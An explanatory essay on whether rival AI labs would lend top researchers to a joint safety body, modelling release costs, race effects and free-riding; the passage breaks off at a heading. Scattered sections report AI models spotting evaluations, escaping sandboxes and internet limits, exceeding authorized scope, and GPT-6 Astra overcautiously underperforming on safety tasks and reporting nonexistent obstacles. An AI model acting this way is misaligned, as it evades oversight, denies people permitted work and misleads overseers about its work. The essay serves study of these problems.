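# Whether rival AI labs would staff a shared safety research effort with their strongest researchers

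## What a shared safety research effort is and what staffing it requires

A shared safety research effort is a body or programme in which researchers from several rival frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, work together on making AI systems safe. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and seven outside experts grade company safety practices, also covers Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the other five a D- or lower. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A lab can only send researchers it has, so for now the question of who would staff a joint effort is mostly about three companies, perhaps four.

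*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) gives one of the fuller descriptions of a shared safety research effort. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI at the time, proposed an "AI Safety Project" that they likened to the physics laboratory CERN. It would own large amounts of computing power, obtain access to advanced models through agreements with the developers, and recruit the world's leading experts in AI and AI safety. They were less sure that recruiting these experts was wise. The difficulties that stand out in their summary are getting access to the models and diverting talent from the labs.

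A shared safety research effort could gain more from a few exceptional researchers than from a larger number of merely good ones, even if it had the money to hire them, provided safety research depends on new ideas as some other AI research has. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and computing power as the technical inputs to AI, with human expertise needed for all of them. They cite the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's leading models. Its inventors contributed a new idea while using about as much data and computing power as earlier researchers already had. One invention in capabilities research is weak evidence that safety research advances in the same way, but most proposals for a joint body seem to assume that a few exceptional people matter more than a large headcount.

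### What the researchers would work on

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) defines safety research as work that tries to make AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. The agenda came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some of them staff at frontier labs. It covers even incident response and the screening of DNA orders. Four kinds of work matter most for staffing because they differ in how much inside knowledge of a lab they require.

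Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and tendencies. According to Ho and colleagues, much of it can be done through an API, which lets outside software send a model questions and receive answers. This may be getting harder because some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Casper and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo concluded the results could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

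Alignment, the property Apollo was trying to measure, means that a system's behaviour, goals and values are the ones its makers intended. Alignment researchers create or modify models to achieve this, so many of them need to run training themselves, or at least know how the lab runs it.

Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural evaluation, which shows what a model does without explaining how. Interpretability researchers need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its architecture, both of which labs guard closely. However, Ho and colleagues note that the work may not need the latest and most sensitive model.

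Monitoring means watching a system in operation and stepping in when it misbehaves. One method relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that an automated reader can catch signs of intended misbehaviour there, but that this opportunity is fragile because changes in training could make the written reasoning less legible or less honest. They leave open which training pressures do the damage and how much of each is tolerable. Researchers who train reasoning models are best placed to answer these questions, and the frontier labs employ many of them.

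So a shared body could do a fair amount of evaluation with capable outsiders, but the closer its work comes to training, the more it depends on people with recent experience inside a lab. Ho and colleagues warn that hiring these people away could leave the labs with too little safety expertise of their own, and that safety research may go best alongside frontier development.

### Why the results could serve every lab

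Casper and colleagues call safety research and information "areas of mutual interest" when developers can collaborate on them with little risk to themselves. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. A few high-profile accidents can make the public uneasy about a technology wherever it is used, so each firm benefits when its rivals avoid them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that exchanging methods keeps labs from duplicating work, and that testing one another's models lets them catch blind spots specific to one company.

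Ho and colleagues argue in a footnote that companies may underfund safety by default because it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A joint body would collect contributions that no single lab has enough reason to make alone.

However, the argument covers only part of the field. Casper and colleagues leave out areas of sensitive intellectual property. They also observe that worries about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A lab that solved those problems first would have a better product to sell, so research that is a public good can also give a lab a commercial reason to keep it private. Verification mechanisms are an easier case because they let a company prove that it is keeping a commitment without exposing proprietary information. *In Which Areas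 of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which deals with states such as the US and China, also identifies verification as particularly well suited to cooperation. Starting a shared effort with verification would require less of the labs than starting with alignment training.

### Research bodies, standards bodies and testers

Much of what people call AI safety cooperation involves no joint research. Felstead lists several forms of collaboration that labs can carry out without moving any researchers, such as reporting incidents to one another, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause development at some threshold.

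Standards and testing bodies need different staff from a research body. A standards body decides what counts as an adequate test or an honest incident report, and a testing body applies those rules to particular models. Both need people who are good at measurement, auditing, drafting and negotiation, and both need some distance from the companies they judge. A lab's best interpretability researcher may be a poor choice for such a job, and may have a conflict of interest if her employer's model is due to be tested. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, belongs in this category. A research body looks for new methods, so it needs people who can choose a promising problem and change course when an experiment fails.

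Embedded evaluators can also be mistaken for staff of a shared research effort. They are outside experts who work within a lab, with access close to that of its own staff. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed permanent access for third-party evaluators in September 2026. A lab could honour that proposal in full by hosting outside experts, without lending any of its own researchers.

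### Four ways to contribute

A researcher's commitment to a shared effort can range from a few evenings to the rest of a career. The table shows the usual arrangement for each form, but contracts vary, above all in who pays for a secondment.

| Form | Who employs the person | Who pays | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time co-authorship | The lab | The lab | The co-authors, within limits the lab sets |
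| Secondment | The lab | The lab, sometimes with repayment by the shared body | The shared body, until the person returns |
| Dual appointment | Both | Each for its share of the person's time | Each for its share of the person's time |
| Resignation and a new job | The shared body | The shared body | The shared body |

Co-authorship requires the least from labs, and it attracts very senior people. In the paper by Korbak and colleagues, 22 of the 41 authors listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Each of the three labs also supplied one of the three senior authors, but the two first authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The paper argues a position and lists open questions, so no lab had to provide access to a model. A note on the first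 page says the views are those of the individuals and not necessarily of their institutions. The paper is good evidence that top researchers at rival labs will put their names to a common argument, but it provides very little evidence about whether their employers would spare them for a year.

A secondment is a fixed period of work for another organization, during which the person remains employed by their home employer. It appeals to both sides because the researcher keeps a job to go back to and the lab gets back someone who has learned something. Its weakness is divided loyalty. A secondee who expects to return to the same managers in eighteen months may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses them.

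In a dual appointment, a researcher holds posts at the lab and the shared body at the same time. Ho and colleagues suggest this, or a lighter advisory role, as a way to keep safety expertise near the models. The researcher stays current on the lab's systems, which is valuable to the shared body but also most likely to worry the lab's lawyers. When a model launch and a joint experiment fall in the same week, the researcher will probably put the employer with more influence over their pay and prospects first.

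Resignation removes most or all of the conflict of loyalty, because the researcher leaves the lab and works only for the shared body. It is also the only one of the four options that does not need the lab's agreement.

### Who counts as one of the strongest researchers

A promise to send "top talent" is hard to check, so a usable definition has to let an outsider tell from a list of names whether a lab sent its best. Here, the strongest researchers are the people a lab would pay most to keep, judged by its counter-offers and by what they lead. Their standing among other researchers serves as a cross-check.

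The counter-offer an employer makes when a researcher threatens to leave is a useful measure of how much it values that person, because it costs the employer money. Companies rarely publish counter-offers, though, so outsiders mostly see the bids of the firms doing the hiring. Felstead cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple in 2025 with a package worth more than $200 million. That gives a sense of the market's upper end, but it is Meta's valuation, not Apple's, and Pang's field was building large general-purpose models. Pay tracks what a person adds to the company's products, so it could badly undervalue someone who is good at finding reasons not to release one. Counter-offers also miss researchers who are content and have never looked for another offer.

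Leadership is easier to observe, because papers, company announcements and the technical reports that accompany new models often show who led a project. But using leadership to identify the strongest researchers favours managers, some of whom have not run an experiment in years, over the person two levels down whom the whole team relies on.

A researcher's standing among peers can be judged by citations, prizes and invitations. These lag behind the work and don't reflect research that labs keep secret, which may be a lot of the research at the frontier. Conference lists depend on who was free and willing to take part as well as who was good. This applies to the contributors to the Singapore agenda, who include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

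When the measures disagree, leadership of major technical work is probably the best guide, because outsiders can verify it and labs have little reason to put weak researchers in charge of important projects. Researchers should also be compared with others across the whole company. Ho and colleagues hoped a joint project would draw in researchers who would not otherwise work on safety, and a lab that sent the best member of a small safety team might still be holding back its best scientists.

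### Three conditions for a move

For a strong researcher to arrive at a shared body and do useful work there, three things must be true.

1. The employer releases the person, or tries to keep them and fails.
2. The law leaves the person free to work on the problem.
3. The person wants to go.

The first condition can be met with or without the lab's consent. Co-authorship, secondment and dual appointment all need consent, which depends on everything the lab expects to lose by letting the researcher work elsewhere for the time involved. A researcher can also resign if the lab fails to retain them.

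Legal freedom depends on the researcher's own obligations, such as protecting trade secrets and complying with any non-compete clause, and on whether competition law allows the labs to cooperate. Felstead argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter labs from working together on safety even if the fear is unfounded. That uncertainty persists. Fladgate notes that when Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in September 2026, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions.

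Ines, a hypothetical researcher, leads interpretability at a frontier lab. A new joint institute offers her a two-year secondment to build its interpretability group.

Suppose first that she wants to join and the lawyers see no obstacle, but her lab has a major model due in four months and refuses to let her go. She considers resigning, but stays when the lab doubles her equity and promises her a larger team. The first condition is not met, because the lab has not released her and she has not resigned.

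Now suppose the lab agrees and Ines still wants to go. Her best method depends on details of the model's architecture that her employer treats as a trade secret, and the two sides' lawyers cannot agree on what she may tell colleagues from rival firms. She could take the post and spend two years on problems she considers second-rate, but then the institute would not get the work it recruited her to do.

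Ines might also decline, even if the lab and the lawyers agree, because she doesn't want to spend two years away from the lab's newest models and the colleagues she learns most from. Her lab would then send a capable deputy instead. The institute would fill the post and the lab could say it kept its promise, so counting filled seats would not reveal that Ines had stayed behind.

All three conditions must hold at once, so moderate odds on each produce poor odds overall. In a hypothetical case where each condition held independently for 60 per cent of the researchers an institute approached, only about 22 per cent would be free to do the job. In practice the conditions are unlikely to be independent, because the researcher's lab can influence all three. It could grant leave, license the necessary secrets and let the researcher's shares keep vesting in a single agreement, or make each of these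 harder if it did not want the effort to succeed.

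## What a lab gives up when it releases a top researcher

When Ines's lab refuses to lend her to the joint institute, it has several losses in mind. Together they make up the release cost, and a simple formula keeps them apart:

C = wT + Δp·V + ρR + L

If Ines earns w a year and is away for T years, the lab pays her wT over that time. It would have paid her this anyway, so its loss is the everyday work she would have done, which is worth roughly wT. If the institute reimburses her salary, the lab recovers this part of its loss.

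Δp·V is the profit the lab can expect to lose by weakening its position in the race to build the most capable AI. Δp is how much Ines's absence lowers the lab's chance of leading that race. V is how much more profit the lab would make by coming first than by coming behind. It is less than the value of the whole company, because a lab that comes second still has a business.

She may also never come back, either because she prefers the institute or because a rival whose staff she meets there hires her. The chance of this is ρ, which depends partly on how much unvested equity she would lose by leaving the lab. R is the cost of replacing her, including the months before her successor is fully useful.

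L is the expected loss from leaks. It equals the chance that she reveals something valuable multiplied by the damage this would do, after accounting for any legal protection.

In an example with invented figures, a researcher named Ines earns $2.5 million a year and leaves her lab for two years, so her pay comes to $5 million. Her lab values leading at $100 billion, and her absence lowers its chance of leading by 0.05 percentage points, an expected loss of $50 million. She has a 20 per cent chance of not returning and would cost $30 million to replace, which adds $6 million. Expected losses from leaks add $2 million. The total is $63 million, more than twelve times her pay.

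In the table, only Δp changes from row to row.

| Fall in the chance of leading (percentage points) | Race term, Δp·V | Total release cost | Race term as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $13m | 0% |
| 0.01 | $10m | $23m | 43% |
| 0.05 | $50m | $63m | 79% |
| 0.1 | $100m | $113m | 88% |
| 0.5 | $500m | $513m | 97% |

The race term outweighs everything else once Δp passes 0.013 percentage points, about one chance in 7,700. No lab can measure an effect that small, so a manager who refuses to release someone is basing the decision on a guess about Δp. If an institute paid Ines's salary, the cost would fall from $63 million to $58 million, which probably wouldn't change the manager's mind.

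This result also depends on V, the size of the prize. If V were $10 billion, the race term would be $5 million, the same as her pay. A lab that expects any lead to last only a few months, or several companies to share the market, should use a much lower V.

The $2 million for leaks looks low for a researcher who knows how a lab trains its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and Anthropic redacted much of the public version of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If a leak of that kind lowered the lab's chance of leading by one percentage point,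 it would cost the lab $1 billion in the example, so even a 1 per cent risk of it would add $10 million to the cost of releasing the researcher.

### When one person's absence affects the race

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s in models of patent races, where firms compete to make the same invention and the first to succeed gets the patent. In a simple version, close to the one in Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm has a constant chance per month of making the discovery, called its rate, and more research raises that rate. A firm's probability of being first, p, is its rate divided by all the firms' combined rate.

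Suppose that losing Ines slows her lab by a fraction s until she returns, and that q is the probability that someone wins the race while she is away. For small s, the model gives:

Δp ≈ s · p(1 − p) · q

If a lab has a one-in-three chance of leading, and the race has an even chance of ending during Ines's two years away, the example's 0.05 percentage points correspond to a slowdown of just under half a per cent. In a lab of 1,000 equally productive researchers, losing one would slow the work by 0.1 per cent and reduce the expected value of the $100 billion prize to the lab by about $11 million. The example therefore implies that Ines is worth four or five average colleagues, which seems modest for someone who leads a field.

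The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and small when a lab is almost certain to win or lose. With a 5 per cent chance of leading, the same half-per-cent slowdown would cost about $11 million instead of $50 million. A lab that is far behind or far ahead therefore loses less by releasing people. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers model a race with several stages and reach a related result, that competitors try harder as the gap between them narrows.

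By that standard, 2026 was a bad year to ask the leading labs for people. November scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's best model at 65, OpenAI's at 62 and Google's at 61, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. But those scores cover only released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's progress had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A lab that can't tell how far ahead its rivals are may assume, to be safe, that the race is close.

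The model leaves out accumulated knowledge. It treats each month as independent, so a lab that loses Ines for two years recovers fully on the day she returns. In practice, the lab would still lack the experiments she didn't run, and her successor's mistakes might remain in the codebase. The formula therefore probably understates Δp for people whose work others build on.

### What labs pay to win and keep researchers

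Pay offers provide some evidence about Δp, because a company has to decide what a researcher is worth before it bids. Most of the public figures are press reports about Meta's hiring in 2025, and none of those cited here comes from a company disclosure. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, and The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, then 24, about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years; Meta disputed that description. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he was losing employees to Meta's offers and so had reason to exaggerate them.

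There is less evidence on what labs pay to keep people. The Verge reported that OpenAI gave staff special bonuses in August 2025, with its most sought-after researchers receiving millions.

The reported Deitke offer is $62.5 million a year, or $125 million for a two-year absence. An employer would be unlikely to pay that much for everyday work, so most of it is presumably for the researcher's effect on the race. If the prize is worth $100 billion, $125 million corresponds to a Δp of 0.125 percentage points, two and a half times the figure in the example. For someone paid on this scale, wT and Δp·V largely measure the same loss, so adding them would count it twice.

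Such offers also raise R. If replacing Ines took a $200 million package, counting all of it in R would raise the expected cost of a 20 per cent chance of losing her from $6 million to $40 million. That overstates the cost, because the package also pays for several years of her successor's work, and R should include only the excess over what Ines would have earned. Even so, the example suggests that $30 million is low for the very top of the market.

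These bids were for people who build models. Safety researchers who are experienced but not famous seem to work for far less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety $150 an hour to propose ideas. At that rate, a full working year would come to about $300,000, roughly one two-hundredth of the reported Deitke offer. A fee for a few hours' work is a poor guide to salaries, and the researchers a shared effort wants most would cost more. Still, the gap is wide enough to raise the question of whether a lab would give up little by releasing its safety researchers.

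### Whether safety researchers cost less to release

Some top researchers probably cost less to release. A researcher who studies the theory of oversight, or looks for structure inside an older model, may not affect a product for years. Her Δp is then close to zero, and her release cost falls towards the $13 million in the top row of the table, or below that if her pay is more ordinary.

The case is different for alignment researchers who work on the next release, because an agent that stays within its instructions is also a better product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model it released in September 2026, presents this as a selling point. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorized scope when facing a difficult task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

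Alignment work can also decide whether a product comes out. OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on accurately telling users what it had done. The company had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. A researcher who can increase persistence while reducing that risk is doing both capability and safety work.

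If a model's capabilities are ready in October but its alignment problems will take until December to fix, an alignment researcher who saves a month of that work brings the launch forward by a month, while an extra capability researcher doesn't bring it forward at all. During a delay like this, the lab loses more by lending an alignment researcher than by lending a capability researcher.

Outside tests add to the demand for such people. In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise a target through software it relies on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently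 because it recognized a simulation. Even so, Astra did much worse than its predecessor on the institute's test, although it did much better on OpenAI's test of scope. A lab with such conflicting results needs researchers who can explain the difference, and it would be reluctant to lend those researchers to anyone.

So labs probably lose less on average by releasing safety researchers than by releasing other researchers, but the loss varies widely from one safety researcher to another. A lab asked for "a senior safety researcher" can meet the request while losing little by choosing someone whose work has little to do with any launch.

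### What the training pauses of 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use (Bensinger, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, 2026). OpenAI halted parts of its research several times in the months that followed. In August, it paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

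According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also paused a large run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and restarted it on 28 August. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Mint reports that after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

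A researcher whose training runs have stopped adds less to the lab's progress, so Δp falls, but a short pause makes little difference to what the lab gives up over a long secondment. If Ines's contribution were spread evenly over the two years and stopped completely during a pause, a two-week pause would lower the race term from $50 million to about $49 million, and a six-month pause would lower it to $37.5 million. The actual falls would be smaller, because she could still analyse old results and plan experiments during a pause.

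Who pauses also matters. If every lab stopped together, the race would be less likely to end during Ines's absence, and q would fall for all of them. A lab that stops alone still has rivals moving ahead, and will want its researchers available the day training resumes.

The August pauses probably freed capability researchers more than safety researchers. In an account of its new controls, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of workloads remained paused until it could move them to a more secure setup, and that it was prioritizing safety and alignment workloads. Moving the work also takes skilled people, so lending out a researcher who has been reassigned from training to security does less harm to the next model but may delay the restart of everyone else's work. During a pause, a shared effort would therefore do better to borrow scientists whose experiments are on hold than the people fixing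 the problem that caused it. This could suit an effort that hopes, as Ho and colleagues did, to bring in researchers who would not otherwise work on safety.

### Whether automated research makes experts easier to spare

AI systems now do part of the research. If they can do what Ines does, both s and R fall and the lab gives up little by lending her. If they mainly make her more productive, or create work that only she can check, she becomes harder to spare.

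The strongest evidence that some safety work is replaceable comes from Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic or its fellows programme. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten known alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

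Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and it took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. This comparison leaves out the cost of the training chips.

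The contest favoured the machines because the human researchers submitted one idea and could not revise it, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore say that it is not a direct comparison. They also chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure, which they contrast with harder problems such as scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge). They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. A lab could more easily spare a researcher who mainly improves scores on established tests than one who decides what to test.

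METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, covers AI research more broadly. Zvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was told that AI contributed mainly by assisting researchers and less through fully autonomous work. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR put AI's share at about 80 per cent, and adds that a hiring spree could not explain why the speed-up had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

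A faster pace raises the release cost even if Ines's importance stays the same. If the pace doubled the rate at which the race could end, the chance of it ending during her two years away would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, and the race term would rise from $50 million to $75 million. Benchmark scores may be a poor guide to that rate, but a faster pace does seem to raise it.

AI's effect on Ines's own importance is less clear. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* in July 2026 that coding agents had probably more than doubled the output of individual Anthropic researchers. But if they double everyone's output, her share of the lab's progress and s both stay the same. She becomes more valuable only if AI helps her more than it helps her colleagues.

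The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive on average. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speed. But if it is even roughly right, it is odd that overall progress only doubled. Progress may have been limited by computing power for experiments, in which case one more researcher matters little. It may instead have been limited by good judgement about which experiments to run, in which case the strongest researchers matter more than before. METR did not see significant bottlenecks to further progress, but was not confident about that.

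AI still seems weak at this kind of judgement in safety research. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests it, and Zvi reports that once a shortcut is removed, scores decline over time, with OpenAI's models falling below chance. He also offers a less worrying explanation, that the answer key reflects one group's research philosophy and the models' answers differ from it.

A finding that OpenAI published on 4 November gives labs another reason to keep their safety experts in-house. When the company's researchers used GPT-6 Astra for safety work, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the publication, they tested this with coding tasks that had the same technical content. They changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research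 and the other like capability research. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no difference between the two.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically sabotaging safety research. Its simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious. The performance gap almost disappeared when the researchers excluded every case in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical concern, and telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50 per cent. The existing monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, according to the OpenAI account quoted by Zvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. ITHome describes one researcher whose project made no progress for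 days until they switched to another model.

A less experienced person might have concluded that the project was impossible. Labs could fix this fault or use a different model for safety work, so the problem may not last. But the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the OpenAI safety document discussed in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. While the problem continues, a lab that automates more of its safety research will need people who can tell whether an idea failed or the model did not really try. Those are among the people a shared effort would most want to borrow.

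## Why each lab may send weaker staff than it wants others to send

A lab deciding whether to release a researcher has to weigh what it would lose against what it would gain, and much of the benefit goes to its rivals. If a researcher on loan to a joint institute finds a better way to detect deception in models, every member lab can use it. The research is a public good, so a lab can free-ride by contributing less than its share and still using the results.

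Let b be the benefit each lab gets from one researcher's work at the institute, and let c be what her own lab loses by lending her. With n member labs, the group gains if nb exceeds c, but her lab gains only if b exceeds c. If c lies between b and nb, lending her helps the group but hurts her lab.

Suppose there are three labs and each fills one seat at the institute. The figures are invented.

| Nominee | Release cost | Benefit to each lab | Net gain to the sending lab | Net gain to all three labs |
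|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong researcher | 10 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Ordinary researcher | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

Each lab gets a payoff of 5 if all three send strong researchers and 2.6 if all three send ordinary ones, so they would all prefer the first outcome. But if the other two send strong researchers, a lab gets 10.2 by sending an ordinary one. Sending an ordinary researcher instead of a strong one leaves a lab 5.2 better off whatever the others do, so each lab sends ordinary staff while wanting the others to send strong researchers.

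The example has a weakness. A lab would also lose 10 by releasing ten ordinary researchers, but each lab would gain 12 from their work, more than twice what it gains from the strong researcher's. Sending ordinary staff hurts the group only if seats are scarce or if no number of ordinary researchers can do what the strong one does. Seats are rarely that scarce, so the main reason to want the strongest people is the belief that a few of them can solve problems that others can't.

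It also assumes that every extra researcher adds the same benefit. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models computer systems whose reliability depends on several parties' combined effort, with diminishing returns. In the model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others do nothing. This can be the "wrong" party, because one that cares less might have done the work at lower cost. If the parties are identical, adding more of them raises the ideal amount of effort but leaves the total unchanged. By that logic, adding a fourth or fifth lab to a joint institute would produce no more research, and total effort would fall further short of the ideal.

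### When partners cannot judge a nominee

The labs could agree to each send a strong researcher, but the agreement only works if they can tell whether each other's nominees are strong. A nominee's managers have watched her work for years, while her future colleagues from rival labs may know little more than her publication list, which leaves out whatever her employer kept secret.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this kind of ignorance can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. In his example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Owners know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so both sides could gain from every sale. But at a price of 1, owners keep any car better than 1. The cars on sale then average 0.5 and are worth only 0.75 to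 buyers, who won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the better remaining cars leave the market too, and the average falls again. At every price, the cars on sale are worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody trades.

Partners in a joint institute give something in return for a nominee, such as influence over the agenda or good researchers of their own, and this takes the place of the price in Akerlof's model. If they expect mediocre people, they give less, and labs then hold back anyone better than mediocre. In the three-lab example, a strong researcher is worth 15 to the group, and their lab loses 10 by releasing them. That ratio of 1.5 is the same as Akerlof's, and in his model the market collapses whenever the ratio is below 2. An ordinary researcher is worth 3.6 to the group and their lab loses only 1, a ratio well above 2, so the institute would fill up with ordinary staff rather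 than stand empty.

Hidden quality also limits what rewards can do. If the institute pays the same for every seat, a lab gets the money whoever it sends, so it is still 5.2 better off sending the ordinary nominee. To change that choice, the reward has to depend on quality, which partners can't see. Akerlof points out that in such markets the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group, because buyers judge them all by the average. A lab that sent an excellent but little-known researcher would improve the institute's reputation but get only part of the credit.

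The problem is smaller for famous researchers. Outsiders can see which major projects they led, so a lab can't easily exaggerate their ability. But it is still hard to judge how well a famous nominee is working now. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams*, a 2017 paper on teams whose members know their own condition better than anyone else does, uses an example from cycling. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that managers had his team work for a contender for the overall title on a day when that rider was unwell and Cavendish was strong. A joint institute could make the same mistake by organizing its work around a famous researcher who is exhausted or who spends her evenings on her employer's next model.

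*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981) concerns how hard people work once they have joined a team. Members free-ride when they can observe only their total output and divide all of it among themselves. Border (2004), in lecture notes on the same problem, proves that no rule for dividing the output leads everyone to make the ideal effort. Suppose three labs are at that ideal level, where a little less effort saves a lab about as much as the team loses in output. If one lab eases off and output falls by 1, that lab's share must fall by at least 1, or it will gain by easing off. Since nobody knows which lab eased off, the other two shares must fall by at least 1 as well. The shares would then fall by at least 3 in total, which is impossible if the labs divide all the output and it has fallen by only 1.

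The team can avoid this problem if it is willing to give up some of its output when it misses a target. Each member gets a fixed reward if the team succeeds and nothing if it fails, and an outsider keeps the rest. Withholding safety results from the labs would defeat the purpose of a shared effort, so the outsider would have to withhold money or something else the labs want.

Measuring output in more detail also helps. *Joint Production in Teams*, a later reply to Holmstrom, finds that a rule that divides everything the team produces among its members can usually produce ideal effort if the number of separately measurable outputs exceeds the members' total number of choices divided by one less than the number of members. With three labs that each choose only how good a researcher to send, the threshold is 3/2, so two measurable outputs would be enough, but the institute would need to measure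 research results soon enough to reward them. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when only joint output is visible, which favours an institute of three labs over one of ten.

Working together repeatedly may also help, because partners can respond to weak nominees by sending weak ones themselves. In the three-lab example, a lab that breaks an agreement to send strong researchers gains 5.2 in that round, then loses 2.4 in every later round if the others never trust it again. The lab is better off keeping the agreement only if it values each round at 68 per cent or more of the one before. If each round is a two-year secondment and there is an even chance that the AI race ends during it, the lab would value the next round at no more than about 50 per cent of the current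 one. The threat of retaliation is less effective still if partners need a year to notice that a nominee is weak.

### What models of joint research leave out

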